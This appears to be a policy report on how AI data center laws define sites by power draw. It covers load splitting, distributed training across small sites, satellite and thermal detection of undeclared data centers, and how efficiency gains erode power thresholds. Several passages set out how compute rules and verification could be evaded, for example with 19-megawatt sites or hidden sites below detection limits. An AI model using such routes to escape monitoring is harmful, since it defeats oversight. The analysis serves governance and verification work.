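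Florida's new data center law, the Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), applies to customers with an expected monthly peak load of at least 50 megawatts at a single location, measured as the highest 15-minute average. It counts all tenants of a shared building together and forbids customers to split the load at one location into smaller connections to avoid the rule. But it expressly excludes load "aggregated across multiple locations owned by the same customer." The law took effect on July 1, 2026, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*.

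One company could therefore own two 49-megawatt sites in different towns and stay outside the law. Colorado's bill would close this gap with a combined limit. The legislature that passed the law was mainly worried about very large loads at a single location, but an AI rule with the same wording would be easy to avoid.

### How wind developers split their projects

American energy law has dealt with this problem for over forty years. A 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, requires utilities to buy electricity from small renewable power plants. A plant qualifies only if its capacity, together with that of other plants "at the same site," is no more than 80 megawatts. Congress left the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to decide what counts as the same site.

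In 1980 FERC decided that power plants within a mile of each other were at the same site if they had the same or affiliated owners and used the same energy source. According to the law firm Stoel Rives, FERC confirmed in a 2012 dispute over two wind facilities that a distance of more than a mile was a safe harbor, meaning opponents could not argue that the plants were really one project.

A well-documented case of splitting comes from Idaho, where a state rule offered a standard price to wind farms that produced no more than 10 megawatts on average over a month, while larger farms had to negotiate. According to the Idaho Supreme Court's decision in *Idaho Power Company v. Idaho Public Utilities Commission* (2013), the developer Wasatch Wind first considered a 150-megawatt wind farm. In March 2010 it asked the utility, Idaho Power, for a price for 60 megawatts. In August it instead requested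 two contracts, each for less than 10 megawatts on average, and ten days later it set up a second company. Each project would have 21 megawatts of capacity and limit its output to qualify for the standard price. Idaho Power asked for the exact locations to check that the two projects were at least a mile apart.

Idaho's three largest utilities complained that large wind farms were being split into 10-megawatt projects, according to North American Windpower's *Idaho PUC Adjusts Size Cap For Wind Projects*. The state commission responded by cutting the limit for wind and solar projects to 100 kilowatts, effective December 14, 2010. Wasatch Wind's contracts took effect two weeks too late, and the court upheld the commission's decision to reject them.

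Splitting the same 42 megawatts into 100-kilowatt pieces would have taken 420 projects, so the new limit made splitting pointless. It also took the standard price away from developers who wanted to build only one modest wind farm. The limit was supposed to be temporary but still applied ten years later, according to the Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Final Order No 34794* (2020).

FERC changed its test in 2020, forty years after adopting the one-mile rule. The new test applies to plants with affiliated owners and the same energy source.

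| Distance between plants | 1980 rule | Rule since December 31, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One mile or less | Same site | Same site |
| More than 1 but less than 10 miles | Separate sites | Separate unless a challenger shows otherwise |
| 10 miles or more | Separate sites | Separate sites |

In the middle range, FERC considers whether the plants share features including transformers, control systems, permits, leases or lenders, and whether the same company built them within 12 months, but no single factor decides the case.

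There is still dispute over how often developers split projects to get around the old rule. FERC's *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020) records both claims that developers had placed plants slightly more than a mile apart and counterclaims that there was little or no evidence of this. FERC concluded that the practice "may not be an everyday occurrence" but was likely enough to justify the change.

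Developers objected that some of the factors were weak evidence. A few companies maintain a large share of American solar farms, and unrelated plants cluster around substations because connecting there is cheaper. A Montana utility worried instead that developers arrange their ownership so that their companies are not legally affiliates. It wanted FERC to consider shared equipment when deciding whether owners were affiliated.

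The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the new test in *SEIA v. FERC* (2023). Solar companies had argued that "site" refers only to location. The court answered that people would call the zoo and the reservoir in Central Park parts of one site, but would not normally say that of a zoo and a reservoir just over a mile apart elsewhere. The court also relied on Congress's instruction to FERC to define the term. The Moratorium Act does not tell any agency to define "otherwise connected," so the government would have a weaker basis for an equally flexible test.

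FERC's factors would need some changes to work for data centers. Shared substations and construction dates are weak evidence of whether two sites train models together. A high-capacity cable between them, or one company using the chips at both, would be better evidence. A distance limit would also be less effective for data centers, since a signal takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to travel 10 miles through fiber.

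### Evidence of bunching below megawatt thresholds

There is little evidence yet on whether data centers cluster just below megawatt thresholds. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, sets special rules for customers whose load exceeds a default threshold of 75 megawatts (Mayer Brown, 2025). There seem to be no published reports of projects clustering below that threshold, though the law is still new. The law also applies to anyone who takes over a large customer's connection request (COMPASS, 2025), so a developer can't avoid it by selling the project.

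California has older thresholds. Its energy commission treats a data center's backup generators as a power plant, which needs a full state license at 50 megawatts or more unless the commission grants an exemption, available only up to 100 megawatts. At least two projects that sought an exemption, Laurelwood in Santa Clara and Great Oaks South in San Jose, had planned maximum loads of 99 megawatts. Their developers may have sized them to stay under the limit, but two projects are far too few to establish that planned loads bunch just below it.

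Since 2022, the Netherlands has restricted data centers that both need at least 70 megawatts and cover more than 10 hectares. Bunching just below these limits would be harder to detect from power figures alone, because a developer can avoid the rule by using less land instead of less power.

### Why training usually happens in one place

Groups of chips that train on different batches of data usually combine their results after each step, as they did in Meta's Llama 3 run. Reddy (2026) says in *A Link Budget for Learning* that developers normally train a large model in one data center because of this exchange at every step.

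Take a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 2 bytes. A full update is 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits, so sending it over a link of 1 terabit per second takes 16 seconds. Let *S* be the time to send an update, *t* the computing time for one step and *H* the number of steps between exchanges. If the chips wait for each exchange to finish, the share of time they spend waiting is:

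*S* / (*Ht* + *S*)

The table assumes that each step takes 10 seconds of computing.

| Link between sites | Bits per parameter | Time to send an update | Time lost, exchanging every step | Time lost, exchanging every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terabits per second | 16 | 0.16 seconds | 1.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 | 16 seconds | 62% | 0.5% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 16 | 27 minutes | 99% | 35% |
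| 10 gigabits per second | 4 | 7 minutes | 98% | 12% |

A company with very fast cables between its sites can train across them in the usual way. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) cites an Epoch AI study that found this feasible for 23 large data centers connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber and drawing 10 gigawatts in total, an average of 435 megawatts each. The design was meant to get around the limits of local power grids, so companies may have reasons to divide training among sites even if no law encourages it.

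### Training with rare exchanges

Companies without such fast cables can exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on its own data for *H* steps. It then calculates how far each parameter has moved since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the model they all started from, and continue from the new version. For *M* sites, the average change is:

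Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (starting parameters − site's parameters after *H* steps)

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent between sites by a factor of *H*, the number of training steps each site runs between synchronizations. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times and lets the chips keep working during the transfer, which removes most of the waiting.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes part of each site's work. Rahman estimates this loss as α × log₁₀(*H*), where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters and smaller for larger models. At that value of α, exchanging every 300 steps would waste about 12 percent of the computing, and exchanging every 50 steps about 8 percent. Waiting for exchanges over the 1-terabit link would waste another 0.5 percent and 3 percent, respectively.

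The number of copies can matter much more. In the runs that Rahman modeled, averaging many copies wasted between 10 and 85 percent of the computing. Splitting Colossus 2 into 62 sites could therefore waste much of its computing, while splitting it into three or four probably would not. The estimates are uncertain at this scale because they rest on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters.

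Compression reduces the link capacity that sites need. Reddy simulated four sites training a tiny network over 1,000 kilometers of fiber and found that 5 bits per value were enough, instead of the usual 16. A single wavelength of light in the fiber could then carry 158 billion values per second, up from 52 billion, so an update for a trillion-parameter model would take 6 seconds to send instead of 19. Nobody knows whether 5 bits would be enough late in the training of a large language model, since Reddy tested only the early stages of training a small one.

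Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that lets each group of chips continue without waiting for the others. A central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. The main aim is to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips did useful work 40 percent of the time as a single group and 86 percent of the time when split into 16 independent groups. Models trained with this method performed about as well as those trained in the usual way. The groups can all be in one building, but a company that adopts the method for reliability will find it easier to divide them among several sites later.

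### The largest runs so far

The table compares three published runs that used slow links. Ansari is the source for INTELLECT-1, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) for Google's run, and Rahman for the run described in *Covenant-72B* (2026).

| Run | Parameters | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Between continents, with an exchange every 38 minutes | Completed pre-training |
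| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 2–5 gigabits per second between four US regions | Matched single-site training on standard tests |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | Ordinary internet, with updates compressed 146 times | Matched Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta |

Covenant-72B's chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, so the slow connection caused little delay. But the run used only 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 as many as a recent frontier run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) described it as unclear whether these methods could keep up with the frontier, and no published run has shown whether they can.

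Frontier companies have also trained across several sites, presumably with much faster links. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had pre-trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centers at once, but it did not publish the model's size or how much efficiency it lost.

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed training-compute threshold by using sites too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule, though at a much higher cost. That cost is currently a good reason for most companies not to try, but a ban on large sites could make it worth paying.

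### Inference is easier to divide

Inference needs almost no communication between sites. One rack can hold and run a whole model without exchanging data with other racks, so an operator can put copies at many sites and send each question to any site with spare capacity. A 20-megawatt site has enough power for about 100 GB200 racks. A reply of 1,000 tokens is roughly 5 kilobytes of text, so one uncompressed update of the trillion-parameter model contains as much data as 400 million replies.

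Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent secret training. Under their proposal, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but an outside connection that could carry only text. Such a limit is harder to set now that training can work over much slower connections, with sites exchanging compressed data infrequently.

Some training also resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Different sites can generate the answers separately and send back mostly text. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on computers around the world.

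A threshold applied to each site does little to limit how much AI a company can run. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small inference sites may together rival one large deployment, even if none crosses a threshold. A rule meant to limit the total would have to add up all the computing that a company owns or rents, wherever it is.

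## Finding data centers that have not been declared

A rule that adds up all of a company's computing works only if the government knows where the computers are. Inside the United States it usually would know, because the owner of a large site needs building permits, an electricity supply and often an air-quality permit. Undeclared sites are a bigger worry for international agreements, since one country may want to check that another has declared all its data centers. In that search, power draw and cooling equipment serve as clues instead of legal definitions, so they are useful only if an outsider can detect them from a distance.

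### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, and then looks for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers identified the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

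To estimate a site's power, the researchers identify the kind of cooling equipment, count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space that each unit takes up. Images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less show enough detail for this. Epoch has compared the same features with the rated capacity of hundreds of cooling products, which gives it a formula for the heat that a unit can remove. Two further steps give the site's power:

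IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak ratio of facility power to IT power

The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Epoch assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about a site.

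One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Applying the formula to these figures gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies a capacity of about 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the formula's result.

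Epoch has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, it can compare its estimates only with less certain figures, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. Those estimates are 77 to 118 percent of the comparison figures. Epoch adjusted its formula using some of the same figures, so the comparison is not an independent test. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

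Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The formula also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, whose cooling systems are hard to analyze from above.

Epoch therefore looks for several kinds of evidence about each site. Its six estimates of the facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which draws on Epoch's project, likewise warns against relying only on permits and company publications.

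Epoch estimated that its database covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media. The estimate rose to 44 percent in September 2026 and 46 percent on December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily secret, because Epoch concentrates on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later and leaves out many that their owners have never tried to hide. Most of its searches begin with public information, so its coverage is also weak evidence about how many secret sites anyone could find.

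### Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch used the same method on a Chinese site, with much less help from public records. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examine a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has built nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. The buildings in the northern zone probably hold ordinary servers, because that zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two and its cooling equipment did not change for at least six months. An analyst who looked only at size and shape might have counted them as AI data centers. Cottier and Bye excluded them and estimated that four buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

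They then had to work out which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored ghosts around them. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so the ghosts indicate that the fans were turning. Cars were also parked in front of one building. On this evidence, three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026.

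Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the current IT power of those three buildings at 170 megawatts and projects 216 when the fourth opens. The four-building total is lower than 286, apparently because Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by the share of racks reported to be in use in the area, about 76 percent. Rooftop cooling towers show how much heat a building could release, but it isn't possible to see from above whether the racks inside are full.

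To convert power to computing capacity, Cottier and Bye also had to assume that each building uses the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimated that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), or 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Someone who knew only the site's power would overestimate its computing capacity. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of computing to power, 170 megawatts would support about 211,000 H100-equivalents, 2.6 times Epoch's estimate.

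The Horinger site was public from the start. Officials held a ceremony when work began in October 2023, and the local government announced the fourth building's completion filing. Analysts did not have to discover the site, but the case is good evidence that they can measure a known one in a country that publishes little.

### What smaller sites look like

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data center can be before outsiders can no longer tell it from other buildings. They divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: controlling the chips at known sites, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden sites. They expect finding hidden sites to become unworkable first as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. The table gives their descriptions of data centers of three sizes. The last column adds how long each would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, again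 at 40 percent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly on much larger buildings | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 8 years |
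| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings | 80 years |

The clue to a 10-megawatt data center is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A data center of that power fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. But the country has almost 6 million commercial buildings, so that 3 percent is still well over 100,000, and an analyst also has to judge the size of the towers. Small buildings usually have compact units on the roof, while a 10-megawatt data center has rows of tall towers on the ground.

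At 1 megawatt, cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a data center from other buildings, because hospitals use the same chillers. A 0.1-megawatt data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have air-conditioning units similar to those it uses.

A single site small enough for satellites to miss would therefore take too long to train a frontier model from scratch. It could still run a finished model or share a training run with other sites. The Moratorium Act's 20-megawatt threshold is well above the size at which buildings become hard to recognize, so if a developer split a large cluster into 19-megawatt sites to stay under the threshold, satellites would probably still detect them.

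### How little evidence supports the 10-megawatt figure

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

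The sample included only four small sites, and a program that misses half of all small sites would miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size below which the program starts to fail might be anywhere in that range.

The perfect score for large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were. If there were ten, a program that misses one large site in five on average would still have an 11 percent chance of finding them all. With 100 large sites, that chance would be practically zero.

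Searching a whole country would also produce false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand American commercial buildings would give people almost 6,000 candidates to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence.

### Thermal images and electricity records

Some of that other evidence depends on the consent of the suspected country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides methods into three groups: those that need little or no access, those that need the country's approval, and those that depend on special rules for hardware. The next table shows which of four ways of finding a site need access.

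| Method | What it adds | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite images | Cooling equipment, generators, progress of construction | Nobody's in the country searched |
| Thermal satellite images | Whether the equipment is giving off heat | Nobody's in the country searched |
| Drones and aircraft | Closer views, including from the side, and thermal images | Whoever controls the airspace |
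| Electricity records | How much power a customer uses and how steadily | The utility's |

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces. Its main use is to tell a working data center from a finished building that is still empty. Cottier and Bye had to make this distinction from vapor and blurred fans. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to learn when a site starts up and what kind of cooling and power equipment it has.

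Satellites can now do some of this. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and says the image shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. Its resolution is 3.5 meters, so a 2,000-square-meter building would cover about 160 pixels and a large cooling fan only one or two. This is fine enough to show that part of a site is warm, but too coarse to count fans.

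Surface temperature does not show whether a site runs mining machines or AI chips, since both heat their surroundings. It is also hard to convert into megawatts, because most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor.

Electricity records measure power more directly, but they are similarly ambiguous. A steady 10-megawatt load could also be a factory, a bitcoin mine or a large hospital, and a 1-megawatt load could also be a hotel, a supermarket or a cold-storage warehouse. At 0.1 megawatts, Koopmanschap and Barten count millions of customers with similar loads in the United States alone. Records also omit power that a site generates for itself, which is becoming more common. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers.

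Records are most useful when combined with images, because the two can fail for different reasons. A building that looks like a warehouse may use far too much electricity for one, and a factory with a plausible electricity bill may have far too many cooling towers. Comparing the two would give investigators a shorter list of sites to check than either would alone.

American records of data centers may soon improve. On November 27, 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). About 1,400 respondents would have to file, and the agency is taking comments until January 26, 2027. The survey would depend on owners' answers, so it could not reveal a secret site by itself, but officials could use the list of declared sites to look for large, steady loads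 that don't match any site on it.

### What warm-water cooling changes

Methods that look for cooling equipment work only if designers keep using equipment that analysts recognize. A data center needs chillers when the water that cools its chips has to be colder than the outside air. Direct liquid cooling removes heat so effectively that the water can be much warmer, 40 degrees Celsius or more in some designs. A dry cooler, which is a radiator with fans, can cool water that hot on all but the hottest days, so the operator needs few chillers or none.

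A large site will still need a lot of outdoor equipment to release its heat, but the amount of heat that each fan represents becomes less certain. A dry cooler's capacity is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the water and the air. In 30-degree air, the same unit releases about twice as much heat from water at 50 degrees as from water at 40. An analyst who can count the fans but doesn't know the water temperature could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Applying a formula for chillers to dry coolers would add another error, much like the one Epoch made at Fairwater.

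Chillers also use a lot of electricity, so removing them lowers the ratio of facility power to IT power. For a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, Epoch's default ratio of 1.4 gives an estimate of 140 megawatts of facility power. If the site achieved the ratio of 1.1 that ASHRAE considers possible with liquid cooling, it would actually draw 110 megawatts.

Large sites without chiller plants already exist. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus called Galaxy, in the city of Ulanqab, with "a cooling design without central chillers." Its owners plan up to 800 megawatts of IT power and finished the first 120 within a year. Inner Mongolia is cold for much of the year, so a site there can more easily do without chillers, even if its cooling water is not especially warm. Galaxy is far too big to overlook, but estimating its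 power from its cooling equipment would take a different formula from the one for sites with chillers.

### Could anyone hide a large site?

All the detection limits above assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They call this judgment very uncertain, and note that few people have studied the question and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research does not reflect.

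Chip sales limit how large an undeclared data center could be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures showing that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a weak limit by itself, since a million chips could supply a secret site about as large as Colossus 2. But at about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, such a site would need 1.3 gigawatts, which would be very hard to miss. Together, chip sales and power draw make a secret frontier-scale site unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against one with 20,000 chips.

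Some researchers trust human sources more than satellite images. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. However, they describe the effectiveness of all three human-based methods as unclear, and note that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

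The more people know about an undeclared data center, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If each person had a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would talk within a year would be 92 percent with 500 people and less than 10 percent with 20. Real people are not independent in this way, because a government would choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talked, but a larger workforce still makes a secret harder to keep.

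Building a large data center takes a lot of people. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers at 22 data center projects in the zone around Galaxy, or about 1,400 per project. Many of them would not know what the building was for, but they could describe its electrical and cooling equipment. A container with 100 H100-equivalents might need only a few people, so human sources, like satellites, become less useful for sites that small.

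Optimists can also point to nuclear arms control, where the strongest monitoring systems have had no known major failures and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted, although weaker earlier systems missed some (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). Any violation that nobody detected would be missing from that record. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect from far away than data centers, because they shake the ground and release particles that about 300 sensor stations can pick up, while a data center gives off mostly warm air.

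*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its proposals include installing monitoring hardware inside the data centers, but inspectors can do this only at sites they already know about.

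## Which proxies weaken as hardware and software become more efficient

A law that defines AI data centers by power draw and a search for cooling equipment both depend on how much electricity a site uses. Developers can do more AI work with the same electricity each year because new chips perform more operations per watt and new training methods need fewer operations. A fixed power threshold therefore permits more AI work each year, even if nobody redesigns the site.

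### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing capacity adjusted for better software. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the operations, a developer who adopts it has in effect twice as many chips. For a single site:

effective compute = IT power × compute per watt × algorithmic efficiency

A power threshold limits only IT power. Suppose compute per watt grows by a factor of *h* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *s*. The effective compute that fits under a fixed threshold then grows by a factor of *h* × *s* each year. To keep it constant, lawmakers would have to divide the original threshold by (*h* × *s*)ᵗ after *t* years.

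For example, suppose 20 megawatts supports 20,000 H100-equivalents today, and each year hardware efficiency improves by a factor of *h* = 1.4 and software efficiency by a factor of *s* = 3. A year later, a new site with the same power could support 28,000 H100-equivalents, which with the better software would do as much work as 84,000 do today.

A site's owner must buy new chips to benefit from more efficient hardware, but new software can make existing chips more productive immediately. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good software, though some have better algorithms and data than others.

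### How fast hardware improves

Most estimates of *h* are close to 1.4. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that rate for the most efficient AI chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives about the same figure. Scher and Thiergart use 1.6.

Google's chips have improved at a similar pace. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 1.5 times a year. Part of the gain came from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubled the number of operations per second on the newest chip. If only 16-bit arithmetic is counted, the rate is 1.4 times a year. The gains were uneven, with performance per watt rising only 6 percent between the 2021 and 2023 generations, then more than fivefold by 2025.

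*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports a slightly lower rate for whole systems, with computing power per watt growing by a factor of 1.34 a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold each year, which implies that computing power per watt grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

These estimates use theoretical peak speed, which chips rarely reach. *CEO-DC* (2025) instead uses results from MLPerf Training, a set of standard tests in which companies train the same models on different machines. On average, energy efficiency doubled every 23 months, again about a 1.4-fold increase each year, but the rate varied widely between tests. On three tests with large language models, efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, a 1.6- to 2.3-fold increase each year. Each of those three figures is based on only two to four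 results, and some of the gain may have come from better software on the same chips.

Prices provide a separate check on how fast performance per watt is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly sold AI chips grows 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent). The cost per watt of AI chips has barely changed, so performance per watt must have grown at about the same rate.

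All of these figures may be too low for sites that mainly run models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have also improved in memory and communication, which operations per second don't measure.

### How fast software improves

Estimates of *s* vary much more. The 2024 study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that algorithmic efficiency grows 2 to 6 times a year. More recent estimates are mostly higher:

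| Source | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because benchmarks become too easy within a few years. MIRI, an AI safety research organization, looked for the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, then measured how quickly that amount fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, but a weighted average of the same results was 60-fold. Other researchers fit statistical models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions. According to Epoch AI's article, a different assumption about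 how software quality varies between companies could make the rate in one of its own estimates up to nine times slower.

Some of the measured progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in a very small training run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern continues, companies with large clusters will gain more from new designs than companies with small clusters. But this would do little to keep a 20-megawatt threshold useful, because a site that size can already complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within months.

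Better training data is probably another major cause. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute used to train the original. Distillation requires a trained larger model, so some small sites can catch up quickly only because large sites trained one first. This is a reason to watch the largest sites even if the main worry is what small ones will be able to do later.

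### How far a 20-megawatt threshold would have to fall

The table shows how low a threshold of 20 megawatts of IT power would have to be set in three years to allow no more effective compute than it does now. The figures are based on compute per watt growing by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, per year | Threshold in three years | Equipment today that uses about that much power |
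|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 MW | 50 GB200 racks |
| 2 times | 0.9 MW | 6 GB200 racks |
| 3 times | 0.27 MW | Just under 2 GB200 racks |
| 10 times | 0.007 MW (7 kW) | Less than one eight-chip H100 server |

The three-year threshold depends almost entirely on software gains (*s*). Raising *s* from 2 to 50 lowers the threshold by a factor of more than 15,000, while raising hardware gains (*h*) from 1.3 to 1.6 lowers it by a factor of less than 2.

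Nobody could enforce a 7-kilowatt threshold, and algorithmic efficiency may not keep improving tenfold a year for three years. But even if it only doubles each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the threshold would have to fall below 1 megawatt in that time. A power threshold can't hold capability constant for long, though it can delay developers with little electrical power.

### Google's Omaha site

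Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates the hardware part of this change. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Compute per megawatt would rise from about 840 to about 2,290 H100-equivalents, a factor of 2.7.

The site's average includes older buildings, so the change from one building to the next is even larger. Each building has about 79 megawatts of IT power. The last column shows how much compute 20 megawatts would support with the same mix of chips.

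| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 28,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 77,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 102,000 |

A 20-megawatt threshold would cover the Omaha site throughout, since even one building is well above it. But as chips become more efficient, smaller sites could do more computing. With chips like those projected for Building 5, a site just under the threshold could have about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That was the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, xAI's original Colossus, in September 2024.

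The projections for 2028 are much less certain than the estimates for the buildings already running. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 320,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha by July 2027. By September, it had moved the projected completion back a year and nearly tripled the projected compute. It had also raised its estimate for the first two buildings from 65,000 to 88,000, although nothing at those buildings had changed.

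The new projection also requires unusually fast efficiency gains. Building 5 would have about four times as much compute per megawatt as Stargate Abilene has now. If compute per watt grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year after Building 3, the finished site would have around 610,000 H100-equivalents, and its compute per megawatt would rise by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.7.

### Power still identifies the largest sites

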